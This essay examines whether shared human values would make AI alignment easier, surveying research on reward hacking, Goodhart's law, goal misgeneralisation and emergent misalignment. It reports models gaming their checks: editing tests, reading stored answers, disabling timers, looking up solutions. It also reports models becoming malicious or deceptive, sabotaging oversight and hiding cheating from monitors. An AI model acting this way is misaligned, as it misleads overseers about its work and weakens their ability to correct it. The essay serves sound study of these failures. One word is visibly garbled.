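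Handing hard choices back to people could lead them to disagree, even if they started with identical values. For example, one person might commit herself to law and another to music, and their values might then develop to fit those commitments.

### Values that change together

A system that tries to learn people's values can also change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that most alignment methods assume a single, fixed reward function. In one of their examples, a system can show a user conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He now wants the system never to show them, even if he later comes to believe them. If he did come to believe them, he would want it always to show them, so no policy is best by both his current values and the values he would have then.

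Now suppose that everyone on Earth is in this user's position. Today they all reject the conspiracy theories, but after enough exposure they would all embrace them. They would all agree with each other before and after the change, but the system would still have to choose between serving people as they are now and serving them as they would become. It might also be harder to notice that anything had gone wrong, because nobody who held the old view would be left to object.

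One way to choose is to score each moment by what the user thinks at that moment, which is roughly what a recommender system does when it maximises clicks. In the example, the first conspiracy theory scores −100, because the user dislikes it. Each later one scores +100, because by then he is a believer. Over H steps, the total is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2),

so a system that plans more than two steps ahead does best by converting him.

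Scoring everything by the user's initial preferences avoids this if he starts out as a sceptic, but if he starts out as a believer, the system will try to keep him a believer. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that served a client's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy thought patterns that he would otherwise have questioned.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change. They find that each either risks influencing people in ways they would not want or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many situations. It isn't always possible to tell from the mathematics alone which influence is bad, because a welcome change, such as coming to enjoy exercise, can produce the same numbers. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, since people usually manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

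Uncertainty about values can make the problem worse. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that is almost sure what a person wants but gives a small probability to her wanting something much easier to provide. The system's expected score may be higher if it manipulates her into acting as though she wanted the easier thing. If the reward for providing that thing is large enough, the small chance that she really wants it can outweigh the likely loss.

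### Whether language models have already solved this

The best reply to these arguments is that language models already seem to have learned a great deal about human values. In the 2010s, some researchers thought a central unsolved problem was specifying a function that could rate how good an outcome was from a description of it. Modern language models arguably come close to doing this as well as an ordinary person. If so, a part of alignment that people expected to be hard has turned out to be fairly easy, though other parts may still be unsolved.

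The reply is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Language models learn from text in which people explain each other's behaviour, for example by saying that a chess player wanted to win but blundered. A developer who trusts these explanations is making a reasonable normative assumption. The proof shows that nobody can derive such an assumption from behaviour alone, but a good one may still be easy to find.

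Training on text may also provide much of the information that Nayebi's agents get by exchanging messages. A model that has learned what people believe starts out much closer to them than a stranger would. It still needs that information, but text is an easy可 source of it. Full agreement would help here too, because writers with identical values would at least give a consistent picture of what they wanted, without the contradictions in the text today's models learn from.

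One answer to this reply is that knowing what people value is different from acting on it. A con artist may understand his victims' wishes better than their friends do. A language model might likewise describe human values accurately while pursuing some other goal picked up in training. People who share the outlook of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute say the hard part was always getting a system to aim at human values, and that good answers to moral questions are little evidence that developers have done so. They think the same problem arises for simpler targets, such as accepting correction or not killing everyone.

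They also argue that what people would say about an outcome is only a stand-in for what they value, so Goodhart's law applies to it. A powerful system that searched for whatever people would approve of most might find outcomes that sound wonderful when described but would be terrible to live in. Shared values would not prevent this, because a misleading description could fool everyone.

Approval may still be a good enough guide for a system that is only about as capable as a person. Skeptics reply that today's models already exploit, to some extent, the gap between what people approve of and what they value, and that human-level systems will help build more powerful ones, which could widen that gap. This objection has some force, but it is about training systems on people's judgements. It doesn't refute the claim that models can predict those judgements well in ordinary cases.

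## Turning an agreed value into a training signal

Even if everyone valued the same things and a developer knew what they were, she couldn't train a system on that knowledge directly. A training algorithm needs a score for each output, often for a huge number of outputs, and she can rarely measure the valued thing itself. For example, everyone might agree that a medical chatbot should make patients healthier, but she can't wait ten years to see which answers did. She can ask doctors to rate the answers now, or count how many patients press a thumbs-up button. Researchers call a measurable stand-in like this a proxy.

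*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing an AI system to writing a contract. An employer can't write down what a worker should do in every situation, so the contract covers only part of what she wants. An AI designer likewise has to translate an intended goal into a reward function and a learning algorithm, and the translation can leave out part of the goal.

### Goodhart's law

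A proxy may do little harm while a system pursues it gently, but Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, predicts that the proxy will become less reliable as the system pursues it harder. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses four ways this can happen, taken from an earlier classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

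The mildest is noise. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality X plus a random error Z. Picking the answer with the highest score then partly means picking the one with the luckiest error. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, an answer with score s has an expected quality of

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 2. But a higher score still means a better answer on average, so this kind of noise makes the results of optimisation disappointing but not harmful. Full agreement on values would reduce the error, because part of it comes from differences between raters' values.

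A proxy can also fail at extremes. If longer answers were better in all the examples a reward model learned from, it may give higher scores to longer answers at any length, and a system trained on those scores will write answers far longer than anyone wants. A proxy may also reward a trait that accompanies quality without causing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Finally, a capable system might manipulate the proxy on purpose. Shared values would do little to prevent any of these failures, since people who all dislike padding can still train a reward model that scores it highly.

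### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the case where a proxy accurately measures some of what a person values and omits the rest. The model has one person, who cares about L features of the world, and one robot, whose reward includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The person always prefers more of each feature. Resources are limited, so past some point the robot can increase one feature only by reducing another.

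One of their examples is a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose also that none can fall below zero. The best outcome is then 5 of each, for a total of 20. But revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality takes some effort, and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designer rewards only revenue and engagement quality. The system ends up with about 7.1 of each of these two and none of the others. Compared with the best outcome, this raises the proxy, which is the sum of the two rewarded quantities, from 10 to 14.1 but lowers the true value from 20 to 14.1.

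Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this is a general pattern. If the robot keeps optimising until the world reaches a stable state, every feature that the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level. This happens because, as long as any of an omitted feature remains, the robot can give up a little of it to get a little more of something the proxy includes.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which that is a disaster. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction would lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. This holds, roughly, when people benefit less and less from additional amounts of a feature, or have to give up more and more to get them. The second is that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the robot eventually pushes the person's well-being below any given level, regardless of which features the proxy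 includes or which algorithm the robot uses.

A million people with identical values could list more features than one person could, but the theorem still applies if they leave out one that matters. It also assumes that the proxy gives that feature no weight at all and that nobody ever intervenes. A reward model trained on many examples may give some weight to nearly every feature, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. Katja Grace makes a similar point, that the errors in learned values are subtler than the omission of a whole feature.

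Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two solutions. First, if the robot can keep every feature omitted from the proxy unchanged, any gain on the proxy is a real gain. But it is hard to tell a robot to leave alone many things that nobody has written down. The second solution is to keep updating the proxy so that it always includes the features the person currently cares about most. This works if the robot never wastes resources, changes the world slowly compared with how often she updates the proxy, and doesn't interfere with the updates. If the robot might waste resources, she can guarantee that she loses nothing only by switching it off immediately.

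Full agreement would make it easier to update the proxy. A company and its critics might argue for years about whether a recommender should count community well-being. People who agreed on priorities would still have to notice the damage the proxy was doing, but they could then change it right away.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Even a proxy that leaves something out can be harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is guaranteed. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

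J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the average total reward that a policy earns. In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the score but makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and no increase in the score can ever do harm.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. If she rewards it only for the attic, that reward is a hackable proxy for what she values, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to her. If she rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because no set of clean rooms is worth less than a set with a lower score.

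That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic is worth a third as much as cleaning the whole house to the owner, but half as much on the proxy. If a clean attic counts as 1 on both scales, a clean house is worth 3 to the owner and 2 on the proxy. Suppose a robot cleans the whole house with probability 5/12, halfway between a third and a half, and otherwise does nothing. This is worth 1.25 on average to the owner, more than a clean attic, but it scores only about 0.83 on the proxy, less than a clean attic. The two functions rank the two options differently, so the proxy is hackable.

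The same argument works for any proxy. Suppose the proxy and the true reward place some policy at different points between the worst policy and the best. Some lottery between the best and the worst will then fall between those two points, so one function will rank the lottery above the policy and the other will rank it below. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that choose at random at each step rather than once at the start. If a system can use all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives them all the same value. The same is true when only policies that already score well are considered. But if the system has only a finite set of policies to choose from, and they don't all amount to the same behaviour, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists.

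Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task, such as cleaning, will be hackable relative to everything else people care about. To be safe, developers have to restrict what a system can do, limit how hard it optimises, or use methods that don't maximise a reward at all. People who agreed about everything would still face this choice, because the theorem compares two reward functions and assumes the true one is already fixed.

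The definition is very strict, however, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One wrongly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no training run would encounter it. The definition also counts harmless pairs, in which an excellent policy gets a low score. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would give no credit for doing so. Hackability makes reward hacking possible, but it takes experiments to find out how often it happens.

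### An experiment with a single judge

Gao and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family, which were far weaker than today's. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced the human with a reward model, called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.

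They used the gold model to score pairs of answers to the same request and recorded which answer scored higher. This gave them 100,000 comparisons, and they kept a tenth for testing. They used the rest to train the proxies, smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which answer the gold model would score higher. Finally, they optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

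The experiment contains no disagreement, because a single judge made every comparison and always chose the answer it scored higher. Real reward models learn from people who disagree, which adds further errors.

Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is chosen. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both methods, they measured how far the optimised outputs had moved from the original ones as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

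The proxy score kept rising as they optimised harder. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and R is the improvement over the original model. They chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it with n as high as 60,000, and it predicted the results well.

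The best-of-n curve is easy to work through. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, picked here for simple arithmetic, the slope α − 2βd reaches zero at d = 2, so that is where the gold score peaks:

| Distance d | Answers to choose from, n | True reward R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score from 147 answers would help a great deal. With 24 million to choose from, the chosen answer would be no better than the first one generated, even though its proxy score would be very high.

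Simple noise can't explain the drop in the gold score, because normally distributed errors would never have caused one. Gao and colleagues think the score fell mostly because the proxy became unreliable as the optimised answers grew less like those it had learned from.

Larger proxies did better, and so did proxies trained on more comparisons, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Optimising a larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, produced about the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the proxy on fresh judgements during reinforcement learning should help, though they did not test this.

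So people who agreed could probably push the peak further out, because they could pool their judgements into one large, consistent dataset. It isn't clear how far. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. The gold model in their experiment was already perfectly consistent, yet its proxies still failed.

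The experiment is artificial, and human judgement may differ from a gold model. But its main omissions probably make the problem look smaller than it is. The gold model was right by definition, whereas a person may prefer an answer that only seems to be what she wants. The language models were also too weak to manipulate their proxies deliberately.

The problem also persists without a reward model. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, so there is no separate proxy to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve found for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, using GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for the true reward.

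*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a more recent, harmless example. OpenAI wanted to give ChatGPT more personality, so it built a reward model to favour a "Nerdy" persona. That reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI then trained further models on the resulting outputs, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. Presumably everyone at OpenAI agreed that this was undesirable.

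### Cheating at tasks whose aim nobody disputes

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) predicted that it would become more common as AI agents and their environments grew more complex. Much of the recent evidence comes from programming, where software can score the work automatically and everyone agrees on what the program should do.

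METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, described many cases of reward hacking by OpenAI's model o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). One task was to write a program that performed a calculation as fast as possible. Instead of doing the calculation, o3's program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already worked out, and returned that. It also disabled part of the timing mechanism, so it seemed to run almost infinitely fast.

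The rate of reward hacking varied widely between tasks. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another set, where the model could see all the scoring code. On one task, o3 eventually did it in every run. METR thinks it may have missed cases, so the true rates could be higher.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of this. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the fast program fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten, though on some other tasks it consistently said its exploits were acceptable. METR also tried adding instructions to one task, with 20 runs for each version. In the results, which Rogero reproduces, the model planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original wording, 80% when told not to cheat, 95% when told to use only methods the designer had probably intended, and 70% when the task was presented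 as serving research on Alzheimer's disease. With so few runs, the differences between these rates mean little, but all of them are high.

METR also paid people to do its tasks, with more money for better scores, but it knew of only one person who had cheated in a similar way to o3. A few others had used simpler tricks, such as starting the clock late. So the faulty scoring alone doesn't explain what o3 did. METR suspects that the model learned to exploit scoring software during training, where doing so would have earned it a higher reward.

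One difficulty with such counts is deciding what is cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this in *ImpossibleBench* by giving models tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The researchers altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that the answer is 2 while the test requires 3. They told the models to follow the instructions and not to change the tests, so an honest model would pass none of the tasks.

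OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in a set based on repairs to real software, but only 2.9% in a similar set of short, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a test and returned the expected answer, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything.

By June 2026, cheating was common enough to interfere with measuring what a model could do. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reported a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, its normal rule, and over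 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. R&D World reported that leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

Rogero collects other cases from 2026. He quotes METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. The software company Cursor had another model examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark, and judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution rather than working one out. These figures come from tests chosen partly because they reveal cheating, so they are a poor guide to how often it happens in everyday use, where the evidence is thinner. The research organisation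 Transluce looked for cheating, such as false claims of success, in transcripts of real programming sessions, and judged it severe in nearly 2% of them.

### Whether these are ordinary bugs

A software engineer might object that test suites have always had holes, that engineers find and patch them, and that this involves no deep problem about values. Skalse and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care.

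This is right about some of the cases. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes between flaws in the environment, such as a glitch that lets a system skip the task, and flaws in the reward itself. A developer can fix a flaw in the environment by closing the loophole. For example, METR could have hidden the stored answer that o3's program found in memory. But if the reward favours the wrong behaviour, as with the goblins, the developer has to decide what to reward instead, and the replacement will be another proxy. The distinction is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment together define the task.

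Some newer models cheat less, as we would expect if developers were steadily patching the problem away. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The improvement was smaller among OpenAI's models, and in general the more capable models cheated more. Rogero reports a similar pattern from Cursor, though there the GPT models were the exception. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers to early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit the processes that give them feedback.

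These results are hard to combine because the tests use different tasks and different definitions of cheating. A model can also look honest because a test is too easy. Rogero cites work by Kunvar Thaman in which models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. So the measurements don't show that cheating rates reliably fall or inevitably rise from one model to the next. Rogero reaches the same mixed conclusion in his survey, although he wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that the technical problem is severe.

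Specific precautions can greatly reduce cheating. On one set of impossible tasks, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by changing the instructions so that they asked the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. On another set, giving GPT-5 a way to hand the task back to a human cut the rate from 54% to 9%, but the same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating but worsened performance on the ordinary tasks.

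Other patches have not stopped models from trying to cheat in other ways. When Qwen's developers blocked some of the commands their agents used to find answers online, the agents tried other commands. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test.

Conflicting values don't explain any of this well. METR observes that developers already have a commercial reason to prevent reward hacking, because customers don't want programs that only pretend to work. Yet METR saw reward hacking in models from several companies. Competition may leave those companies less time to fix it, and full agreement on values might give them more.

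Even with more time, they would still have to choose a method. The obvious one is to have a second model watch for cheating and to penalise the first whenever it is caught. METR warns that this also rewards cheating too subtle for the monitor to detect, and some experiments have found that models trained this way learn to hide what they are doing. METR prefers to use the monitor to find the flaw in the scoring software and then fix it. It also said that if blatant cheating disappeared, it would have to check more carefully before concluding that the models had stopped cheating.

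## How a correctly trained system can still learn the wrong goal

Reward hacking depends on a flaw in the score or in how software calculates it. Even if a developer removed every such flaw, so that each score in training matched what everyone valued, the system could still learn the wrong goal. This is because training only scores the system's behaviour in the situations it meets there, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour in all of them.

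### Goals that fit the same training

Suppose a system can face ten situations, and in each one of two actions is right. Training covers seven situations, and the system learns to act correctly in all seven. There are 2³ = 8 ways to choose actions for the other three, so eight rules would give a perfect score in training. Only one is right in all ten situations. If a thousand people with identical values had scored the seven situations, the same eight rules would still fit. Covering an eighth situation would cut the number to four.

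Real systems face far more situations than anyone could list, yet they often behave sensibly in new ones. Shah, Varma and colleagues explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that the rule a neural network learns depends on its inductive biases, meaning the kinds of pattern its design and training favour. It also depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers the network starts from. Neither factor depends on how many people endorse the score.

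A developer who watches a system do well in training is therefore like someone guessing a chess player's aims from her moves. Unlike that person, the developer can put the system in new situations where the possible goals lead to different behaviour.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin.

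During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random place. It still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards in training, and the agent had learned to go right.

A later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. However, an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident, and a baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

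Langosco and colleagues also placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin, and doing it in more levels helped further.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just going right. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through. Yet the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. The critic had therefore learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses the agent's actions.

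In another test, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. This wasn't obviously a mistake, because the training never showed whether colour or shape mattered. People who ranked outcomes identically would all give the same answer if asked which one mattered, but the developer would first have to think of asking.

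Langosco and colleagues expect systems to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the real one or that give more frequent feedback. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

### When a failure counts as goal misgeneralisation

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a case where a model in a new setting is capable of pursuing the intended goal, but its behaviour fits a different goal. They count a model as capable if a little extra training or a better prompt would be enough for it to do the task well. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

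In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it shared its world with an expert bot that already knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always went the wrong way. The agent followed the new bot and kept losing points, although it could observe its own score and would have scored about zero by doing nothing. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of capability rather than a sign that it had learned the wrong goal.

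In another example, the agent earned points for collecting apples and lost them when monsters caught it. Shields gave protection but no points. An agent trained only on short games, where monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. The short games contained enough information to avoid this, because the agent was sometimes rewarded for an apple and never for a shield. But a preference for shields scored well enough in those games that training did not remove it. Agents trained on longer games, which included stretches without monsters, did not have this problem.

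In a small game, developers can fix this by adding data, because they know what they left out. For a general assistant, they have to guess which differences between training and use will matter. Großmann points out that all the main training methods require a model to generalise from a finite number of preferences, examples or principles. Full agreement on values would let more people help with the guessing, but they still would not know which situations they had missed.

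### Bad behaviour that spreads

Language models sometimes generalise much further than anyone expects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

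*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that how often the model gave misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. The rate was 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards because the results were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

The same gap exists here between what the training rewards and what the model learns, although this isn't strictly goal misgeneralisation, because the researchers deliberately trained the model on bad answers. "Write unsafe code" and "be malicious" both fit thousands of examples of unsafe code. Giordani (2025) recounts in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that, in the original experiments, the effect did not appear when the model trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The effect therefore seemed to depend on what the code implied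 about the assistant as well as on the code itself.

A model may learn the broader lesson because general misalignment fits the training examples better than a narrow rule does and is a more stable solution, according to research summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026). In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models made them behave better. They also produced general misalignment by training models on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance, and by using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. The reinforcement learning result shows that a model can become misaligned without copying examples of bad answers.

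Other researchers have had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models (models whose parameters anyone can download), both among the largest. In 5 of the 7 open-model training runs that showed the effect, they could avoid it by stopping early and still keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

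Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 sets of training data. If r is the rate of some bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, they measured the change as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

so a rise from 20% to 60% would count as 0.5. Averaged over eight kinds of behaviour and all the datasets, the change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. They found no clear relation to size. The two newest models changed least, which might be encouraging, but Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design and the fine-tuning may not have reached much of it. Ministral also lost some general ability, which could account for part of its high score.

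### Repairs that may only hide the problem

After Wang and colleagues had induced emergent misalignment by training a model on insecure code, about 200 good examples fully suppressed its misaligned answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests some caution about such quick repairs. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to restore a model almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in answer length. With lengths equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

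A model can also pass the usual tests and still have the bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they told it to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 25%. They also tried training on insecure code first and then on as many as 10,000 good conversations, but such cues could still bring out some misalignment.

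These models had in effect learned to "behave badly when the request looks like code", a rule that fits the mixed data just as well as general good behaviour does. Dubiński and colleagues still think the repairs may be worth using, because they also reduce the rate of bad answers when the cue is present.

### Learning to cheat, and what else comes with it

Developers don't normally train models on deliberately bad answers, but they sometimes reward cheating by accident. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on the effects of this, using programming tasks from the company's real training process. They first told a model about some ways to cheat, either by describing the tricks in its prompt or by training it on invented documents, such as blog posts, that discussed them. One trick was to end a program early in a way that the scoring software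 counted as success. The models learned to use the tricks during reinforcement learning, and they then also behaved badly in unrelated tests.

One attempted repair was to follow this with ordinary training on human feedback, but according to Dubiński and colleagues, the misalignment persisted in some contexts. Another is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. The reward stays the same, but a model that cheats is now following instructions, so the training does less to make it a dishonest assistant. Anthropic has used this method to train its own models. In separate fine-tuning experiments, Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompting removed misalignment on standard questions, but prompts resembling the inoculation prompt could bring it back, even if they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when the models trained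 on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the Anthropic result with open models. Their models learned to cheat fairly reliably but became misaligned much less consistently. When the prompt described the tricks, the most misaligned models they list had average misalignment rates of 4% to 6.4% across the tests. With invented documents, one small model reached 12.8%, mostly because it framed a colleague in 65% of runs of one test. Inoculation prompting had no clear benefit.

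Golechha and colleagues didn't know all the details of Anthropic's training, so the difference could come from the models, the methods or the tests. OpenAI's results also fall in between. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. It seems that learning to cheat can lead to other bad behaviour, and that nobody can yet predict when it will.

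### Good behaviour can spread too

If training a model on unsafe code can make it malicious, a modest amount of good training might also have wide effects. Wang and colleagues found some support for this, since good examples could repair their models even when they were unrelated to alignment. On this view, alignment is feasible largely because models tend to generalise broadly, as developers could never train a model on every case.

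The most systematic evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to run AI agents that worked as alignment researchers. The agents tackled ten known failures, one at a time:

- flattery, where a model gives in to a user's false belief
- jailbreaks and prompt injection
- power-seeking, deception and reward hacking
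- unsupported claims and hidden uncertainty
- social bias and violations of privacy

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one on a small open model for about half an hour, and shared the results. Three to five benchmarks measured progress on each failure. If a model's safety score on a benchmark went from b to s, where 1 is perfect, the method had closed (s − b)/(1 − b) of the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero.

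The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The trained models also did better on almost every failure in longer simulated conversations. These benefits did not generalise when the agents worked on only one benchmark, much as the CoinRun agent needed to see the coin in more than one place.

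The agents also beat proposals from 28 experienced human researchers, although the humans had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. In a separate trial, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 and brought its score on the simulated conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

The agents reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. In two comparison runs on flattery, the full team of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and their method needs a benchmark for each failure, so it can't find failures that nobody has thought to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research is hard to check with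 benchmarks like these, and that automated researchers could make systematic errors in that work without anyone noticing. The results are still good evidence that developers can reduce known problems at low cost, and that the improvements extend beyond the cases they trained on.

### Where people's values enter

None of these experiments depends on people disagreeing. The game awarded points for the coin, and nobody thought the agent should run past it. Nobody involved wanted GPT-4o to recommend violence either. The researchers chose what to train on, and they or their software scored the results by a single rule, so the model faced no conflicting wishes.

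Values do matter when researchers decide what counts as misaligned. They usually have another language model grade the answers. The grading prompt reproduced in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) sets a scale from 0, for "completely misaligned with human values", to 100, and a coherent answer that scores below 30 counts as misaligned. The prompt doesn't specify whose values. One of Wang and colleagues' test questions is about the model's political beliefs, and people with different politics might well grade the answer differently. Wang and colleagues also chose not to count a wish for more power as misaligned unless it was malicious or illegal. Golechha and colleagues were even stricter and counted only clear cases, such as evil intent, power-seeking or deliberate harm.

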